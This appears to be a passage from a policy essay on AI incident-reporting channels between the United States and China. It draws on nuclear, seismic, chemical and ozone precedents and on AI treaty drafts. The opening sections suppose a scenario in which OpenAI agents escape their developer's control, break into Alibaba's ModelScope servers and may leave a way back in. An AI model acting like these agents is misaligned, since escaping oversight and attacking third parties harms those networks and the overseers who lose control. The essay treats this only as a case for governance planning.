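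The Chinese side would want to know which of its machines the agents had reached, what they had copied or changed, whether they had left a way back in, and whether they had attacked anyone else in China. It would also want to know whether the American government had obtained any of the copied data. ModelScope would have secrets to protect, such as unreleased models or the names of government customers. If the agents had used an unpublished flaw in ModelScope's software, China's rules on security flaws could forbid the company to explain it to OpenAI.

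OpenAI would also want to know whether Alibaba's engineers had recovered any code or text the agents left on Chinese servers, because it might help them copy the model. OpenAI would be reluctant to admit how long it had taken to notice, or that the agents ran on an unreleased model, if they did.

Some of this information is much easier to send than the rest. If Washington gave Beijing a list of the addresses the agents had used and the traces they had left, ModelScope could block them and look for damage, and a hostile recipient could do little else with the list. It would be sensible for Washington to send the list within hours and leave the explanation of how the agents had escaped control, which is riskier to share, for a public report after OpenAI had fixed the problem.

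The example also depends on OpenAI running its own model. If an unknown person in a third country had used an open-weight Chinese model for the same attack, the developer would have no records of it and no way to shut the model off, and the Chinese government could truthfully say that it knew no more than the US government did.

### The record of the military crisis lines

The United States and China have had direct lines for emergencies since the 1990s, but these have often failed when needed. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Two years later, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan, and for hours Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls. The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to open a telephone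 link, which does not itself oblige either side to answer.

China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 by cancelling a call between regional commanders and two regular series of military talks, including one on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime, so handling a subject through civilian channels did not protect it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused the US defence secretary's request to talk. High-level military contacts did not resume until after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

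China's leaders evidently see cutting off contact as a way to express displeasure, while American officials tend to think contact matters most when relations are bad. Chinese officials have also argued that safety arrangements encourage American ships and aircraft to operate closer to China's coast. That objection hardly applies to AI, because a hotline between Washington and Beijing is very unlikely to make a company like OpenAI more careless with its agents.

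A closer precedent is the cybercrime hotline that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to in 2015, along with regular talks between ministers. The talks went on for about two years, under two American presidents, and then lapsed. Officials could end them without breaking any obligation, just by not arranging the next meeting.

Military contacts had improved by late 2026. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers held the talks on safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times (2026). In September the governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, ABC News reports. It is still unclear whether anyone would answer during a new crisis over Taiwan, when an unexplained cyberattack would be most dangerous.

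### The duty to report a nuclear accident

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive particles that had blown in from outside. Moscow admitted the accident that evening. By the end of September, governments had negotiated and adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later.

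The convention answers most of the questions that the AI channel has left open.

| Question | 1986 convention | US-China AI channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and threaten safety there | "Incidents", "serious incidents" or threats to national security |
| Who reports? | The state that controls the facility, even if a company runs it | Either government, with no known duty on companies |
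| How soon? | "Forthwith" | No published deadline |
| With what detail? | Time, place, assumed cause, and the size and likely path of the release | Nothing published |
| To whom? | Affected states and the IAEA, at contact points that never close | Nothing published |
| How may the recipient use it? | Freely, unless the sender gives it in confidence | Nothing published |

The United States and China are both parties to the convention, so each already has a duty to warn the other about a reactor accident that might affect it. The convention also covers reactors owned by companies. A government can't use private ownership as an excuse for silence, so it has a reason to make companies report accidents to it quickly.

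Under the convention, states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and all five recognised nuclear powers have said they will. An AI version would probably also need to require states to report incidents at civilian companies, but rely on voluntary promises to report military ones.

But a binding duty doesn't guarantee a warning. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia, a party to the convention, denied that it was the source, and nobody has reported the accident. The levels in Europe were too low to be dangerous, so Russia may not have owed its neighbours a notification even if the ruthenium did come from Mayak. Foreign scientists found out anyway because they could measure the air. An AI agent that broke into a foreign network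 might leave traces there, but one that escaped its developer's control while staying inside the developer's own data centre would not.

The two governments could now copy the convention's terms into an informal protocol. Neither would be legally obliged to report an incident, but they would have an agreed reporting form and a contact on duty at all hours to receive it. Governments agreed on the convention only after a disaster, but they did so within five months. They may be able to agree just as quickly on AI after a serious accident, though having a draft ready beforehand would help.

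### Why nuclear operators talk to each other

Nuclear power station operators, as well as governments, reacted to Chernobyl. These companies and state enterprises realised that they had no good way of learning from one another across the Cold War divide, so in May 1989 they met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Every operator of a commercial nuclear power station now belongs to it, including those in the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Operators in India and Pakistan are also members, although neither country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

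WANO mainly conducts peer reviews. A team of experienced staff from other operators spends two or three weeks at a power station, watching people work and interviewing them. The team compares what it finds with the best practice elsewhere and tells the managers what to improve. Members also report equipment failures and mistakes to WANO, which circulates the lessons so that others can check for the same problems.

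Operators are candid partly because WANO keeps the reviews confidential, so a manager who admits to a problem does not expect it to reach the press. The reviewers come from stations that will be reviewed themselves, so they have little reason to show off or to humiliate anyone. The stations also have no commercial rivalry when they are as far apart as Guangdong and Georgia, because they don't compete for customers.

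The strongest reason for nuclear companies to cooperate on safety is probably that an accident at one hurts all the others. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its reactors within months, although nothing had gone wrong at them. An American operator therefore has a financial interest in how well a Chinese one trains its staff.

Because the reviews are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a station has fixed the problems reviewers found. The company that ran Fukushima Daiichi was a WANO member when a tsunami flooded the plant. WANO's members decided afterwards to hold reviews about every four years instead of six.

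### Could AI companies do the same?

AI developers share some of these incentives, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model would bring tighter rules for everybody. But they also compete for the same customers worldwide. A reviewer from Anthropic who spent three weeks at DeepSeek would learn a great deal unrelated to safety, as would a DeepSeek engineer at Anthropic.

Government access to the information is also a problem. Microsoft cut back its early warnings to Chinese security companies because their government can require them to report flaws. State control doesn't by itself rule out cooperation, since China's nuclear operators are state enterprises and take part in the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The difference is that a report about a way into a widely used AI system is far more useful to an intelligence service than one about a leaking pump.

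The existing company groups are much narrower than WANO. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. This is the AI industry's closest equivalent to WANO's incident reports, but all six companies are American. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not sign, and neither did Mistral, the leading French developer.

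American developers also formed a standards body in 2026, which by its nature leaves out Chinese companies. Their exclusion matters more for warnings than for standards, because they can follow published standards without having helped write them but would not receive confidential warnings, which go only to members.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among these first signatories. More had joined by the Bridgetown summit two weeks later. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no common limits on risk and no deadlines, so a company could take a month to share an alert without breaking its promise.

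An American company that wanted to warn a Chinese one today would therefore have to do so without a forum. It could usually describe what its model had done, but its lawyers would worry about explaining why the model had done it. A Chinese company could tell an American developer about a flaw in the developer's own product, because China's rules make an exception for the product's maker. Companies in both countries could build on that exception. Each could, for instance, publish an address for reports of dangerous behaviour by its models and promise to answer within a day. Alibaba would then at least know whom to contact if 700 agents appeared on its servers, even if the US government did not respond.

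## Can exchange last without binding obligations?

As far as outsiders know, the warning channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 does not oblige either country to report anything, so each could read the other's warnings and keep quiet about its own accidents. Some voluntary exchanges have still lasted for decades, and a simple model from game theory helps explain why.

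### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose two governments exchange reports on AI incidents every three months. If both share what they know, each gets a payoff of R. If both withhold, each gets P, which is lower. A government that secretly withholds while the other shares gets T, which is higher than R because it learns the other's secrets and gives away none of its own. The government that shares alone gets the lowest payoff. If they exchanged reports only once, each would do better by withholding, whatever the other did.

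When the exchange repeats, a government that withholds a report risks losing all the reports it would have received later. Suppose each time a government withholds, the other finds out with probability q, after which both withhold for good. Let d be the weight a government puts on the next round relative to the present one, with 1 meaning it cares about both equally. The weight is low if the government is impatient or expects the exchange to end soon anyway.

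By withholding once, a government gains T − R immediately. If the other side finds out, the cheat loses R − P in the next round and in every round after that. The next round's loss counts with weight d, the following one's with weight d², and so on, and the series d + d² + d³ + … adds up to d/(1 − d). Sharing is therefore at least as good as withholding if

T − R ≤ q(R − P) × d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting the terms in d gives the lowest weight at which sharing holds:

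d ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + q(R − P))

A government that meets this condition has no reason to cheat repeatedly either, because it faces the same choice in every round until the other side catches it.

The table uses illustrative payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, because nobody has measured what such reports are worth to a government.

| Chance of detection per round (q) | Lowest weight on the next round (d) | Rounds the exchange must be expected to last |
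|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 11 |

The last column assumes that the government is perfectly patient and worries only that the exchange might end for an unrelated reason. Eleven annual rounds would take longer than any American president can stay in office, while eleven quarterly rounds would take less than three years. Frequent exchanges are therefore easier to keep going, unless shorter rounds make cheating harder to notice.

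Nothing in the model forces anyone to share, so a binding obligation isn't strictly necessary. A treaty can still help through inspections, which make detection more likely, and penalties, which make cheating less tempting. If the chance of detection is 10%, either doubling it or halving the temptation to cheat, T − R, lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.83.

The chance of detecting that a state has withheld information varies widely between exchanges. If a government stops sending seismic data, recipients can see the gap the same day, but an AI accident inside a developer's data centre may leave no trace abroad. Requiring each side to report every quarter, even when nothing had happened, would help a little because a missing report would be obvious. False reports would still be hard to detect.

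### What the model leaves out

Governments are rarely as unforgiving as the two in the model. The United States held back flu data in 2025 and was contributing again a year later. But with these payoffs, suspending the exchange for a single round would never deter cheating, because even a cheat who was certain to be caught would gain 2 now and lose only 2 later. A permanent break could deter cheating, but it could also end an exchange between two honest governments by mistake. If there is a 5% chance in each round that either government mistakes an honest gap for cheating, the exchange will last only 20 rounds on average.

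The model also gives both sides the same payoffs, whereas a country that leads in AI has more to give away and less to learn. If sharing is worth 2 to the leader instead of 3, the leader's threshold at a 50% chance of detection rises from 0.67 to 0.86. The exchange lasts only if the side that gains less meets its threshold.

Governments also depend on companies for incident reports. A developer that discloses an incident bears the embarrassment, while the benefit goes mostly to others. If the developer keeps quiet and the other country then cuts off the exchange, that country punishes a government that did not know it was withholding information, and the company may hardly notice. A domestic duty to report incidents would bring the company's interests closer to the government's.

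The most serious omission from the game is that one government may gain a decisive lead, which would end the exchange. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it believes it can build superintelligence before others can stop it. Suppose both governments think there is a 20% chance each year that one of them will gain such a lead. With annual rounds, neither can give the next round a weight above 0.8, so with the payoffs in the table, sharing requires at least a 25% chance of detecting cheating. If withholding also makes a government more likely to win, T is much higher, and perhaps no realistic chance of detection would be enough to sustain sharing.

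In this model, mutual silence is just as stable as sharing, because a government gains nothing by being the only one to share, so the model can explain how an exchange survives but not how it starts.

### Twenty years of seismic data

Optimists hope that voluntary exchange will eventually lead to binding agreements. Scholefield and colleagues cite Pouget and Dennis, who describe shared scientific understanding as a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. The history of nuclear testing is a good case for checking this idea, because scientists worked on monitoring for decades before governments agreed on a comprehensive ban.

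In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They exempted underground tests partly because they thought seismologists could not reliably distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Within about five years, the methods were as good as governments had wanted in 1963, but governments still set off more than 1,500 underground explosions over the next three decades.

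*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), written by an Italian seismologist who took part in the work, describes how the scientists organised themselves. After an expert meeting in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish researchers concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete, and they wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), and asked it to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data.

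American and Soviet scientists both took part. The group also invited six countries that did not belong to the conference, including Australia and Norway. This cooperation with outsiders was purely technical, but a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, held the important post of scientific secretary for all of the group's twenty years.

The GSE divided its data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, which every station would send routinely. Level II was mainly the full recording, which a station would send on request if an event looked interesting. In the first global trial, in 1984, countries exchanged Level I data, mostly over the network that weather services used. The second, in 1991, added full recordings and used experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington. The third began in January 1995 and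 involved more than 50 countries.

Most of the events in these trials were natural earthquakes, so a government could show that its equipment worked and that it would share data without revealing anything about its weapons. AI testers could likewise practise on harmless tasks, as the Network's members did with school maths.

A country that sent false data to the seismic exchange would also have had a very high chance of being detected, because other countries' instruments could contradict it. The United States had paid for a large group of seismometers in Norway, mainly to monitor Soviet tests. According to PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, scientists compared the seismometers' recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that they had picked up every test.

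### Did the scientists bring about the test ban?

The timing suggests that seventeen years of technical work by the Group of Scientific Experts did not create the political opening for a test ban treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on a ban from 1977 to 1980 and failed to agree, although the group was already at work. Negotiations on the eventual treaty began in January 1994. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that by then the Cold War was over, and Russia, France and the United States had suspended their tests. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that 156 states had supported the negotiations at the UN in December 1993.

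The scientists did have a large influence on the treaty's contents. Its negotiating mandate, quoted by the Acronym Institute, instructed the diplomats to take the GSE's work into account. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, says that the negotiators drew heavily on it. All three worked for the Norwegian seismic centre and are likely to view its contribution favourably, but later events support their account. The GSE's third trial was already running during the talks, and its prototype data centre passed its software to the treaty's permanent centre in Vienna.

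The scientists could not create the opportunity for a treaty, but their preparation helped governments use it, probably mainly because the opportunity was short. Diplomats finished the text in under three years, and in 1999 the American Senate voted against ratifying it. If governments had started designing a monitoring network only in 1994, they might well have missed their chance.

Working together did not persuade every participant to join the treaty. Experts from India and Pakistan attended early sessions of the GSE, but neither country has signed. The Geneva conference could approve a text only by consensus, and Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) notes that the negotiations ended in August 1996 without unanimity. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with India voting against. India's scientists understood the monitoring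 system, but better data could not change their government's objection to the political bargain.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The American and Soviet experiment of 1988 had a more direct effect on a more modest agreement, the two countries' 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had not ratified the treaty, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately.

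Seismic waves travel more easily through the rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, than through the rock beneath Nevada. If American analysts did not allow enough for this difference, a legal Soviet test could look like a violation. The Reagan administration preferred to measure explosions on site, by burying an electrical cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A stronger explosion crushes it faster. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements, which did not require foreign equipment next to its bombs.

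In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan the following month. This let both countries compare their methods on the same explosions. In June 1990 they signed new treaty verification rules that allowed both on-site and seismic measurements. They ratified the treaty, and it took effect that December.

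The two governments had already agreed in 1987 to hold talks on testing and to design the experiment as part of them, so the experiment did not cause the negotiations. But it very likely helped to bring the treaty into force, because the remaining dispute was about measurement, and scientists could settle it by measuring something together. The practical benefit came late, because the treaty took effect seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, which Ringdal and his co-authors date to October 1990.

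An AI experiment on the same lines might have American and Chinese testers examine one open-weight model with both countries' methods to see whether the methods give consistent results. This would be useful if the two governments already wanted to limit some dangerous ability but disagreed about how to measure it. They don't yet have such a limit in mind. The experiment also wouldn't show how to check claims about closed models, and research on verifying those claims is still at an early stage.

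Scholefield and colleagues suggest another way technical work might lead to a treaty. They think people may respond to AI risks only after seeing concrete harm, and they recommend incident-reporting procedures partly to build support for regulation. This seems plausible, because the convention on reporting nuclear accidents followed Chernobyl within months. But if reports build support for regulation, a government that opposes a treaty has a reason to report as little as possible.

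### Does helping outsiders weaken a treaty?

Technical cooperation with outsiders may make a treaty less likely, which is apparently why the test ban organisation reserves live tsunami data for signatories. Suppose an AI treaty limits the size of training runs and gives its members early warnings and test results in return. If China can get the warnings and results without accepting the limits, it has less reason to join. Likewise, an American government thinking of leaving has less reason to stay if it would still receive them.

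Members may also resent paying for something that others get free. The MIRI team points out that companies in member states have to pay for compliance, so companies in states outside an agreement could undercut them. The companies facing compliance costs might then lobby their governments to leave the agreement or not to join it.

The strength of this objection depends on what the members withhold. A small country might join a treaty to get test results it could not produce itself. The United States and China can do their own testing, and either would give up a great deal of freedom by accepting a limit on training. Access to a few more reports is unlikely to persuade them to join. Withholding a warning can also hurt the members, since a cyberattack could spread to them from the unwarned country.

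Access to trade is a stronger inducement, and two successful treaties use it.

### Trade with non-parties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, with states outside the convention. In 2000 the ban was extended to Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Members can sell these to a non-member if its government certifies what they are for, who will use them, and that nobody will pass them on.

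These rules gave chemical companies a reason to support the treaty. American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify it because they would have lost foreign sales if the United States had stayed out. The Senate agreed days before the convention took effect. Despite the restrictions, Egypt and North Korea stayed out, and Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified. Losing some chemical imports evidently mattered less to them than security.

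The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals that destroy it, including some once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Members may not trade these chemicals with states outside the protocol or import products containing them from those states. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy and sell these goods. Every UN member has now joined.

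Trade rules were probably only part of the reason countries joined the treaty. In 1990 the members also created a fund to help developing countries pay for alternatives, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had wanted financial help before they would accept the limits. Because the two inducements operated at the same time, it is difficult to say how much either would have achieved alone.

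One exception in the Montreal Protocol would be useful for AI. Under Article 4, members can trade normally with a state that has not joined if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and has submitted the same data as a member. A similar rule for AI could suit a US president who was willing to regulate AI companies but could not get the two-thirds Senate vote needed to approve a treaty. It would require much more than technical-only cooperation, however, because the state would have to obey the treaty's limits.

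The second exception is for technology that helps to contain, recycle or replace the harmful chemicals. Members must discourage exports to outsiders of technology for making or using the chemicals, but this duty does not cover technology that reduces the harm. The treaty therefore penalises outsiders commercially without denying them the means to do less damage. An AI treaty could likewise restrict trade in chips while allowing members to send safety warnings to anyone. Deciding what members may share would be harder than with refrigerants, because some methods of making an AI model safer also make it more capable.

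### What AI treaty proposals offer outsiders

Drafters of AI treaties have studied these precedents. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) incorporates principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining an agreement. They describe a plan by Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify countries that meet common standards. Certified countries would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. As with Montreal's exception for outsiders that comply, certification would depend on a country's conduct.

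The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much harsher. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban very large training runs and supervise nearly all AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the coalition. Companies in those states could still rent computing power in the coalition's monitored data centres, though the draft's commentary suggests that members could ban this too. The draft also proposes banning imports of AI services developed outside the coalition and letting states that join use the coalition's computers.

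Besides covering trade, the draft encourages members to cooperate in watching for dangerous AI work in states outside the agreement. If members find credible evidence that anyone inside or outside the coalition is trying to build superintelligence, they may sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack it militarily. A member must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips before leaving.

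Outsiders could still receive some safety information. The coalition's technical body would test models trained within the limits, and its director could publish detailed results if doing so might reduce the chance of human extinction. Outsiders would get these results at the same time as everyone else.

These terms follow from the belief that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If that is right, a state outside the agreement endangers all the others, and it would be reckless to treat it like a country that still makes refrigerants banned by a treaty. A government that considers the risk much smaller will see the terms as a threat to bomb its data centres. It might respond by joining, or by building them underground.

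The draft also depends on the United States and China being founders. Denying chips to a third country is feasible while a few companies in the coalition make nearly all of them. It would work much less well against China, which is building its own supply chain, and the United States could not be excluded from the industry because its own companies design the most important chips.

For the period before any treaty, Scher and colleagues describe a gentler path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration and limited sharing of information. They would then open secure channels, notify each other before major training runs, and make confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. Only later would they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The exchange of seismic data similarly began long before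 the obligations did.

The two halves of the plan are hard to combine because the annual disclosures would include the locations and capacities of data centres. A government that supplied these and later decided to stay outside the treaty would have given the coalition a list of targets. A government confident of joining might still take part, but an undecided one would be wiser to disclose its testing methods and incidents first, and withhold the data centre details until it knew what the treaty would say about outsiders.
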